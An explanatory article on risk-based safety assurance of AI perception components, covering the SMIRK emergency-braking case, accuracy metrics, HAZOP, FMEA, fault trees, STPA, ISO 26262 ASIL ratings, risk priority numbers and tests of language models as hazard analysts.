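# Risk-based assurance of AI components: finding, ranking and reducing the risk of wrong classifications and decisions

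## How a model's error becomes a risk in the system around it

In risk-based assurance, engineers check a system that contains a trained model, putting the most effort into the errors that could do the most harm. The model may detect pedestrians in a car's camera images or predict which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. People or other parts of the system act on its output, some of which will be wrong. Most of these errors hurt nobody. Whether one does depends on what the rest of the system does next, how fast things are moving and whether somebody has time to intervene, so counting a model's errors is only the first step in judging its safety.

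### From the camera to the brakes

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for cars that they built and ran only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and software uses the radar data to compute the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if the car and the object both keep their present motion. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network detects a pedestrian, further checks compare the image with the training data and apply simple rules of thumb, such as that pedestrians can't be in the air. If the image passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

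Suppose the network outputs "no pedestrian" for an image with a person standing in the road. At 30 km/h and a distance of 200 metres the time to collision is 24 seconds, so SMIRK would not yet pass the image to the network at all. A car that runs its detector on every image would lose nothing either. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, work out how much room such a car needs:

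d = d_s + d_v + v²/(2μg) + v·t

Here d_s is a margin of 2 metres, d_v the 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car, v the speed, μ the coefficient of friction (0.3, for a slippery road), g the acceleration of gravity and t a processing time of 0.4 seconds. At 30 km/h, with the last two terms rounded up to whole metres, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres.

At 200 metres, the car has 178 metres to spare, and a miss that lasts a whole second uses up about 8 of them. At 20 metres, the same values let the car stop less than a metre short of the person if detection is immediate. If the miss lasts one second at that distance, the car hits the person at about 24 km/h, and if the miss continues, it hits them at the full 30 km/h, which can kill. The boundary moves with speed, and at 70 km/h the formula gives 79 metres.

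Between the detector and the brakes there is often a tracker, software that follows each object from one image to the next and so bridges short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 5%, a run of fourteen would have a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁹. But successive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a person in one image will probably miss the same person in the next. For this reason, Borg and colleagues limit how often a pedestrian may be missed in two or more of five consecutive images, as well as the average miss rate. Unstable labels can also cause harm. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software kept reclassifying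 the victim, which *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) links to late braking.

The planner then uses the list of tracked objects to compute a path and a speed. A false negative leaves an obstacle off that list, and an overestimated distance makes the car appear to have more room than it has. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) identifies these two errors as the critical ones for planning and calls errors with no hazardous consequence "safe mis-detections". *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a way to distinguish hazardous errors from safe ones by running the planner once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, then comparing the two plans. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses physical effort instead, scoring a missed object by the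 peak braking it would require and a phantom object by the speed the car loses in responding to it.

A correct output does not guarantee safety either. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The network recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and full braking barely reduced the car's speed.

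### Terms

An AI component is a trained model together with the processing before and after it, treated as one part of a larger system. In SMIRK, this component consists of the network, the comparison with the training data and the rules of thumb. A component fails when it does not do what the system requires of it. It produces a false negative when it does not report something that is there, and a false positive when it reports something that is not there.

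A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies, adapting a definition from an international standard, call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in passenger service than in military service.

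False positives also create hazards. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for no reason. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but a driver who is watching the road can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it serves its purpose where people will use it. SMIRK's developers used simulated images to verify that the component met their numerical requirements. The network alone produced too many false positives, and only the comparison with the training data brought them below the limit. These tests do not validate the system for real roads, and the developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

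The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can occur when the system operates outside the operating domain, or inside it if the training data left out part of that domain.

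### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A confusion matrix compares a model's outputs with the correct answers. The one below uses invented figures for a detector that processes 10,000 images, 200 of which show a pedestrian in the car's path.

| | Output: pedestrian | Output: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No pedestrian | 30 false positives | 9,770 true negatives |

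Accuracy is the share of correct outputs, here (180 + 9,770) / 10,000 = 99.5%, yet the detector misses one pedestrian in ten. A program that always outputs "no pedestrian" would reach 98% on the same images. A second detector with 5 false negatives and 45 false positives would also score 99.5%, but it would miss a quarter as many pedestrians and raise 50% more false alarms.

Splitting accuracy into precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the model reports) helps only partly, because both still weigh every object equally. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene where a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 55.6%. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, and the paper's safety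 score for the scene is zero. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), by contrast, missing a car that is 50 metres behind and driving away has no consequence.

Averages can also hide where errors occur. On one set of SMIRK test images, the network missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians, a recall of 99.86%. But 169 of those misses were in a group of 778 images with partly hidden pedestrians, where the network missed more than one in five. Of the 191 missed pedestrians, 173 were within 50 metres of the car.

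Feifel and colleagues tested whether the usual benchmark ranks detectors in the right order for safety. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, eleven for each of four network designs, and compared the standard score with a miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians inside the 22-metre braking distance. Both measures average over several settings of the detector's confidence threshold, and the near-field measure counts a detection as a false alarm only if no pedestrian is nearby. The designs that came second and last on the standard score (10.5% and 11.6% missed, on average) swapped places in the near field (2.8% and 1.9%). The benchmark contains 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background and 348 in the foreground, so distant people dominate its results. One design won on both measures and several of the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in ranking should not be overstated.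 Still, a team that chose its detector by the standard score could end up with a worse one for the people closest to the car.

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. At the setting that missed the fewest foreground pedestrians, even the detector with the fewest false alarms produced about one for every two images. The acceptable balance between misses and false alarms depends on how the braking system responds to each.

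### The assurance cycle

The National Academies list eight steps in a conventional safety assessment, from hazard analysis to certification. For an AI component, these steps reduce to a cycle of five activities.

Engineers first identify the wrong outputs that the component could produce and the hazards each could lead to. They then rank these failures by risk, using the methods in the next section, and reduce the worst risks. To do this, they can retrain the model, add a radar that works where the camera fails, add a runtime monitor that checks outputs during operation, or change how the system behaves when the model's output is uncertain. For example, if a car's vision software cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and move closer until the software can identify it.

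The amount of testing should depend on the risk. Four common integrity levels set how rigorously a system must be developed and checked. A set of traffic lights might need only the lowest, while an electronic flight-control system needs the highest. Risk also varies within a single system, so a right turn across a busy crossing deserves more test images and a stricter limit on errors than an empty road. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the test data. If the people who trained the model also choose the tests, the training and test data are likely to have the same gaps.

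Finally, engineers monitor the system in use. On roads and in hospitals, systems encounter things that no training set contained, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease. When engineers find one, they add it to the list of possible failures and repeat the cycle. They have to repeat it because some of the evidence gathered before release rests on assumptions that nobody can check at that stage. For example, a test of whether a component recognises unfamiliar objects includes only those the testers thought of, so it may not show how the component handles others.

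### Why methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Engineers assure ordinary software by writing down what each part must do, tracing each requirement to the code that meets it, and then analysing and testing that code. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older AI, built from rules that people wrote, as "just software" for this purpose. With a learned model, writing the requirements is already a problem. For example, nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels when an image contains a car. A set of training examples replaces the written requirement, but the examples can never cover every input, so engineers have to assume that an input between two examples should receive an output between their labels. Reading the model helps little because its behaviour depends on millions or billions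 of numbers with no plain meaning.

A fixed model makes the same mistake every time it is given the same image, whereas hardware parts break at random. Engineers can guard against random breakdowns by installing a second copy of a part, but a second copy of a model would miss the same pedestrian. The mistakes cluster on particular kinds of input, sometimes for reasons that are discovered only later. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In SMIRK's final test images, 4,126 of the network's 4,255 misses were of a child figure that the developers had kept out of the training data. Almost all of these children stood more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the requirements covered. The network stayed within its limits on misses inside that range, but the same errors would have become a safety problem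 in a wider operating domain.

Small changes to an input can change a model's output. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that the image classifier AlexNet labels correctly, but labels "ostrich" after a change too slight to see. An image has so many pixels that tiny adjustments to each can add up to a large change in the network's calculation. This change was deliberate, and random changes will rarely have this effect. Still, the example undermines the common practice of assuming that if software passes a test on one input, it will also handle similar inputs correctly.

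A model learns rare cases worst, because training adjusts it to lower its average error. If one image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, missing all of them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to that average, and training may well leave those errors in place for a small gain elsewhere. The weakness becomes visible when the model is used where those cases are common. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital can lose accuracy at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients, and models trained on one make of scanner have lost accuracy on images from another. Simulated training data are another source of shift between training and use, because the simulator never quite matches the world. The National Academies favour dividing the operating domain into scenarios and requiring a stated accuracy in each, so that good results on common scenes cannot offset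 bad ones on rare scenes.

The National Academies compare a 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with a common limit for safety-critical equipment, one error in a billion, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 model, and the comparison is rough because most wrong labels on ImageNet photographs would endanger nobody, while the safety limit applies to dangerous failures. Even with a much better model, though, the system would have to reach a failure rate that its AI component cannot reach alone. The Department of Defense adds that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components. Engineers therefore have to choose what to test and what to guard against, and they can base that choice on risk.

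### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence concerns a different part of the path from a wrong output to a harm. An assurance case combines the evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which wrong outputs can lead to harm, and which matter most? |
| Derived error targets | How often may the component fail before the system's risk becomes intolerable? |
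| Statistical tests | How often does the model fail on inputs like those in real use, and how sure is that figure? |
| Formal proof and worst-case search | Can any input within a stated range produce a wrong output? |
| Layered system tests | What happens in the rest of the system when the model is wrong? |
| Experiments on safeguards | How many wrong outputs does a monitor or backup catch, and at what cost? |
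| Records from the field | Which failures and harms occur in actual use? |

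## Finding and ranking dangerous errors by hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. A team of engineers lists the hazards, traces each one to the errors that could produce it, and ranks the results so that they can address the most dangerous errors first. For SMIRK, the emergency-braking system described above, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking. Each hazard can have many causes, and engineers commonly use four methods to find them. The methods differ mainly in where the search begins. The examples below apply each method to a detector like SMIRK's, using invented entries and ratings.

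### HAZOP: searching with guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s to examine chemical plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve with too much flow, where "valve" is the item, "flow" the parameter and "too much" the guide word. The team goes through such combinations one by one:

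1. Divide the system into nodes, each with one function, and map the data that pass between them.
2. List the attributes of each node, such as the content and timing of its output.
3. Combine each attribute with guide words to produce deviations from the intended behaviour.
4. For each deviation that makes sense, look backwards for causes and forwards for consequences.

For the network in the pedestrian detector, part of the resulting table might look like this.

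| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The network reports nobody when a person is in the road | The car does not brake |
| More | The network reports a person where there is none | The car brakes for no reason |
| Part of | The network marks only the person's legs | Later checks may reject a correct detection |
| Late | The output arrives half a second late | At 70 km/h the car travels almost 10 metres further before braking |
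| Intermittent | The network loses the person in every other image | The car brakes and releases repeatedly |

The guide words help a team think of errors other than misses and false alarms. But somebody has to choose them, and the HAZOP standard has none for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses four (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) and identifies eight hazards for a self-driving vehicle in a depot. A longer list would produce more deviations, many of them pointless. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can grow very quickly, that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, and that success depends greatly on the analysts and how well they work together.

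The table can also guide testing. According to *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), researchers have adapted HAZOP to computer vision and compiled a catalogue of situations known to cause trouble. A team can compare its test images with the catalogue to find which situations are missing.

### FMEA: starting from a part that fails

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team reasons from the bottom up. It lists the parts of the system, writes down each way a part could fail (a failure mode), and traces the effects on the whole system. It then looks for causes, rates the risk and decides what to fix.

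Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, analysed how a car's front camera can fail. They divided the camera into five parts (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor) and listed failures such as condensation on the lens and dead pixels. For each failure, they recorded whether the camera would send an altered image or none at all. They lacked the data to rate the risks credibly, so they made images with these defects and measured how much worse six object detectors performed on them.

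FMEA suits a camera because its parts fail in distinct ways, but a trained network's failures are harder to list. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a fault in the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's structure always has the same visible result, a wrong output for some input. They conclude that existing failure analysis still applies. However, an FMEA row that contains only "network misses pedestrian" gives engineers little to work on. Splitting the row by situation, such as partly hidden people, children and people against low sun, makes it more useful because a network's misses tend to cluster in particular groups, as SMIRK's did.

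Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers both FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed these methods for random hardware failures, which occur at measurable rates, but a model's errors are not random. This objection applies more strongly to assigning a network a hardware-style failure rate than to using FMEA to trace the effects of a wrong output, which requires no rate. Even then, a team that considers one failing part at a time will tend to overlook harm that arises from a combination of failures or when nothing has failed.

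### Fault trees: starting from the hazard

A fault tree works backward from a hazard to its causes. The analyst puts one hazard at the top, asks which events could cause it, and breaks those events down into their own causes until only basic events remain. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an "and" gate means that all of them must happen together. The analyst then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the hazard.

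Leaving aside failures in wiring and power, SMIRK's two hazards give these trees:

- **Missed pedestrian** = the driver does not brake AND (the radar does not track the person OR the network misses them OR the later checks reject a correct detection OR the brakes fail)
- **Ghost braking** = the radar reports an object on a collision course AND the network mistakes it for a person AND the later checks accept the mistake

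Each cut set for the missed pedestrian contains two events, an inattentive driver and one system failure. The only cut set for ghost braking contains three events. Every extra check before braking therefore makes ghost braking less likely but adds another way to miss a pedestrian. This conflict is easy to overlook in an FMEA table, where each part has its own rows.

An "and" gate protects people only to the extent that the events below it are independent. Low sun can blind the camera and the driver at once, and SMIRK's network and later checks use the same image. A hospital example in Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, has the same weakness. A model marks tumours on a scan, and a patient receives the wrong prescription only if the model is wrong and the physicians do not notice. Mercolli and colleagues use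 this gate to argue that even an unreliable model can fit into a safe workflow, but they warn against relying on a single barrier. If physicians come to trust the model and look less closely, they are more likely to miss its errors.

If engineers have a probability for each basic event, they can also use a fault tree to calculate how often a component may fail. Each tree covers only the hazard at its top, so the analysis leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed. Timing and feedback are also hard to represent with gates.

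### STPA: starting from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of a theory of accidents by the engineer Nancy Leveson. In complex systems that depend on software, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions among parts that each work as designed. The analyst therefore looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts:

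1. Name the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write a constraint that prevents it.

In the third step, the analyst checks every command for four types of unsafe control action. For the command to brake, they might be as follows.

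| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The system does not brake for a person in the road |
| Given when unsafe | The system brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early or too late | The system brakes when the person is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system releases the brakes because the network loses the person for one image |

SMIRK's simulated collision with a running pedestrian showed that a car can brake too late without any fault. An FMEA would therefore have no failure to list. In STPA, the analyst would record the braking command as too late and write a constraint, such as requiring braking to begin early enough to stop for someone running towards the car. To meet this constraint, the developers would have to lower the permitted speed or trigger the system earlier.

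The control structure should also include people. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who overestimate the abilities of driver assistance and stop monitoring the steering. These drivers can come to harm without any malfunction, but ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended a broader definition. A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers hazards that do not stem from faults.

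A system can cause harm even when it meets a requirement. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this and still force another vehicle to swerve. Khlaaf's safety requirement therefore forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make other vehicles travelling at legal speeds brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

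### How the methods compare

| Method | Starting point | Direction | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A deviation at one node | Back to causes, forward to effects | Unusual kinds of wrong output | Deviations that no guide word suggests |
| FMEA | A failure of one part | Up to the system | Effects of single failures | Combinations, and harm without failure |
| Fault tree | One hazard | Down to basic events | Combinations, and single events that are enough alone | Other hazards, timing, feedback |
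| STPA | Losses and the control structure | Down to commands and their causes | Bad timing, misunderstandings, unsafe interactions | Anyone or anything left out of the control structure |

Few researchers have compared these methods on the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. The experiment counted requirements, so it does not show whether the additional ones would have prevented more serious accidents. Experienced analysts might also get different results.

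Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study by Leveson and colleagues, who compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety process on an aircraft wheel brake. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. This result agrees with the experiment's, but it comes from STPA's inventor. Neither comparison involved a trained model.

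Many teams combine these methods because they have different gaps. Mercolli and colleagues use FMEA with a fault tree, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses a HAZOP with a fault tree for an underwater vehicle.

### Ranking by severity, exposure and controllability

A thorough analysis can produce hundreds of entries, and the team has to decide which come first. In the car industry, engineers follow the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262. They give each hazardous event three ratings:

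- **Severity** runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for situations that occur on almost every drive.
- **Controllability** runs from C1, where nearly everyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved usually could.

The standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the car industry's version of the integrity levels introduced above. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces the conversion tables, which are equivalent to adding the three ratings.

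| Sum of ratings | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D (strictest) |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management) |

Failing to brake for a pedestrian at a city crossing is rated S3 and E4. If the driver is watching and has plenty of room to stop, the event might be rated C1, giving a sum of 8 and ASIL B. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it would be rated C3, giving a sum of 10 and ASIL D, even if both cars used the same detector.

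Exposure measures how often the situation occurs, and none of the three ratings depends on how often the detector is wrong. A team can therefore assign the level before training a model.

The boundaries between exposure ratings are vague. Krisper notes that E2 covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and E3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. If a fatal event is uncontrollable, moving it from E2 to E3 raises it from ASIL B to ASIL C. A team can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by the share of driving time it takes up, and the two can give different ratings. For example, people often step out between parked cars in a city, but these events take up very little driving time. The choice also matters commercially because, according to Krisper, dropping from ASIL D to ASIL C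 halves the development effort.

### The risk priority number and its critics

In FMEA, teams often rank failures by a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × lack of detectability

Each factor runs from 1 to 10, so the result lies between 1 and 1,000. A high score for lack of detectability means people are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. Mercolli and colleagues score occurrence as 1 if the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases and as 10 if it happens in more than 5%. They score a hardware failure in their tumour-marking workflow at 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. A model that lacks robustness gets 8 × 3 × 10 = 240, the highest result in their analysis, because they assume that a wrong output would go unnoticed. If physician review lowered the last factor from 10 to 2, the result would fall to 48.

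The ranking can go badly wrong. Suppose that a team rates two failures of a pedestrian detector like this.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Lack of detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal miss | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Nuisance stop | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

By the RPN, the team should first deal with a stop that annoys passengers, and only then with an error that kills someone.

Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, and a death may be thousands of times worse than a nuisance. A subcommittee of the Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group (PTCOG, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of its own risk analysis of radiation treatment. It adds that priorities become distorted when severity is high and occurrence low, which is the usual pattern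 for dangerous errors in a well-tested system. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example from risk assessment in which two scenarios with the same score differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. The scale is also coarser than it appears, because no three ratings can multiply to a number from 901 to 999, as *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out.

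Krisper objects to the third factor as well, because detecting a failure does not make its consequences less severe. Detection helps only if somebody can still act on it. A warning about a dirty camera could prevent an accident if it appears before the journey starts, but not if it appears half a second before impact.

One remedy is to sort by severity first, so that a failure that can kill gets attention regardless of the product of its ranks. Another is to use scales on which each step stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as often or ten times as bad. Adding the ranks then corresponds to multiplying the real quantities, which is roughly how the ISO 26262 tables work. In the example above, addition gives 15 for the fatal miss and 13 for the nuisance stop, which puts them in the right order. But this correspondence holds only if the steps are equal, which the usual FMEA scales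 do not guarantee.

Krisper would replace ranks with estimates of real quantities, expressed as ranges. Suppose that fatal misses occur between 0.1 and 1 times per million hours of driving, and nuisance stops between 100 and 1,000 times. If the team counts one death as 100,000 times as bad as one nuisance stop, the misses cause 10,000 to 100,000 units of harm and the stops 100 to 1,000. The misses rank first because even their lowest estimate is ten times the highest estimate for the stops. For a full analysis, Krisper proposes simulating many combinations of values within the ranges and comparing the resulting losses with what the organisation will accept. This shows the uncertainty, but somebody still has to supply the ranges and decide how to weigh a death. Ceccarelli and Secci's experience with the camera suggests that the data will often be missing.

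### Accidents and attacks in one analysis

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) applies these methods to the camera-based perception of automated cars. It assesses five known limitations of neural networks using the ISO 26262 procedure for safety and, in parallel, a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the car industry's equivalent for security. In a TARA, analysts rate an attack by its impact and feasibility.

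| Limitation | Hazard | Safety goal | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car does not detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it | Detect objects reliably in varied and unseen conditions | High |
| Inefficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Deliver outputs within safety-critical deadlines | Medium or low, depending on the attack |
| Lack of explainability | Failure modes remain hidden during operation | Monitor and trace perception failures | Medium |
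| Implausible outputs | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Check outputs for plausibility | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | A manipulated input causes a crash or a missed detection | Resist manipulation of sensor inputs or surroundings | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues rated controllability as C3 for late responses, hidden failure modes and manipulated inputs, and as C2 for false obstacles, where they thought a driver could possibly regain control. They recommend stronger training and detection against the high-risk attacks. They rate the risk of an attacker delaying the perception output as low, and would accept and monitor it.

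Analysts can rank deliberate manipulation alongside accidental error when both lead to the same hazard. In one scenario from Pavlitska and colleagues, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. Fog could have the same result, and in either case the car may drive into the vehicle. A team can therefore give both causes the same severity and, if the driver has the same chance to react, the same controllability. The team has to assess likelihood differently, because engineers can estimate how often drivers meet fog, but an attacker chooses the time and place. For attacks, analysts instead rate how difficult the attack would be. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the sticker attack moderately feasible, since the attacker has to get physically close, and they combine this with its high impact to rate the risk as high. They consider it easier to plant manipulated images in the training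 data, and rate that risk as high too.

The safety and security assessments can give the same limitation different weights. Implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact in the study but matter more for security, because an attacker could produce them on purpose. A team that did only the safety assessment might give plausibility checks too little priority.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the paper acknowledges that no incident data or expert panel supports them. The C2 rating for false obstacles shows why this matters. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver would have almost no chance to counteract ghost braking. The systems differ, but a change from C2 to C3 can by itself raise the ASIL by one level. It is also odd to list hidden failure modes as a hazard, because a lack of explainability injures nobody directly but makes other hazards harder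 to find.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis takes a lot of time and experience, and developers of products with machine learning rarely do it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) therefore proposes that a language model carry out parts of a modified STPA, with people checking the critical steps.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects early tests of language models in hazard analysis, which gave mixed results. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. In a HAZOP test of four models, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated for an STPA. Some of these models are now several generations old.

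In the largest recent test, *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses and used them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the cases concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the event under ISO 26262.

The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were much worse at reproducing the experts' account of how the event unfolds, with a best score of 0.200. They often left out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but are weak at rating risk. The low score for how the event unfolds suggests that plausible descriptions also need checking.

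For the ASIL, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.261. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability, the rules beat 13 of the 18. In one case, a car was slowing at an intersection with a vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead. The experts rated it S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. One model's output was C3 for controllability, and this error alone raised the result to ASIL D.

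That mistake would waste effort, while the opposite mistake could leave a hazard without safety measures. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that the experts had assigned to ASIL A, B or C were rated QM. The share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Some models nevertheless became more accurate overall, probably because QM was the most common correct answer.

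The experts' answers are a fairly reliable standard for comparison. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But the two had trained together on the rules and were reviewing existing analyses, so two teams writing new analyses would probably agree less. The test also covers only one type of malfunction, and none of its cases reaches ASIL D.

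A tool can at least make a model's analysis more systematic. Tetteh and colleagues built one for STPA that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a long list does not prove that the analysis is good, and the slots cover only the controllers and commands that the model has already put into the control structure.

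Siddique is more concerned about how a model's draft affects the people who review it. Engineers who begin with a finished list may spend their time checking its entries and stop looking for missing hazards. He estimates that they would spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but this is an assumption in a theoretical model, and he offers no experiment on hazard analysis to support it. The nearest evidence he cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance dropped by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. He advises engineers to do their own analysis before they see the model's, and then use the model to look for gaps, which adds little work even if his concern is unfounded.

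### Hazards that nobody named

Hazard analysis can rank only the hazards that someone has identified. Each method starts from a list of nodes, parts, hazards or commands that someone has to write. If the control structure for an emergency-braking system leaves out the traffic behind the car, the analyst may never consider that the car could be hit from behind. That hazard then gets no ASIL or safety goal, and probably no tests, however carefully the team rates the others.

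A team cannot verify before release that its list of hazards is complete. Siddique gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An analysis based on general knowledge of robots would cover collisions and mechanical failures, but might miss what happens when a person with dementia does not understand a warning signal. Somebody who has worked in such homes would be more likely to think of it. Teams can miss fewer hazards by including people with different experience and by combining methods that start from different points. They can also study accidents involving similar systems, although companies often keep those records private for fear of liability.

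## Deriving a tolerable error rate from a safety target

Engineers use hazard analysis to find which wrong outputs could do harm, then decide how often a component may produce them. They usually start from a safety target, the highest tolerable probability of a hazardous failure in the whole system, and give each component a share of it. For a neural network, unlike a valve or a sensor, they must also convert that share into an error rate per image, because the target applies to an hour or a flight, while developers measure the network's errors on individual images.

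### Targets in aviation

Aviation authorities publish explicit safety targets. Analysts classify each failure by its worst credible effect, and the class determines the highest probability they may accept. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours. A large transport aircraft may lose its flight controls at most once in a billion hours, and no single failure may cause that loss, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

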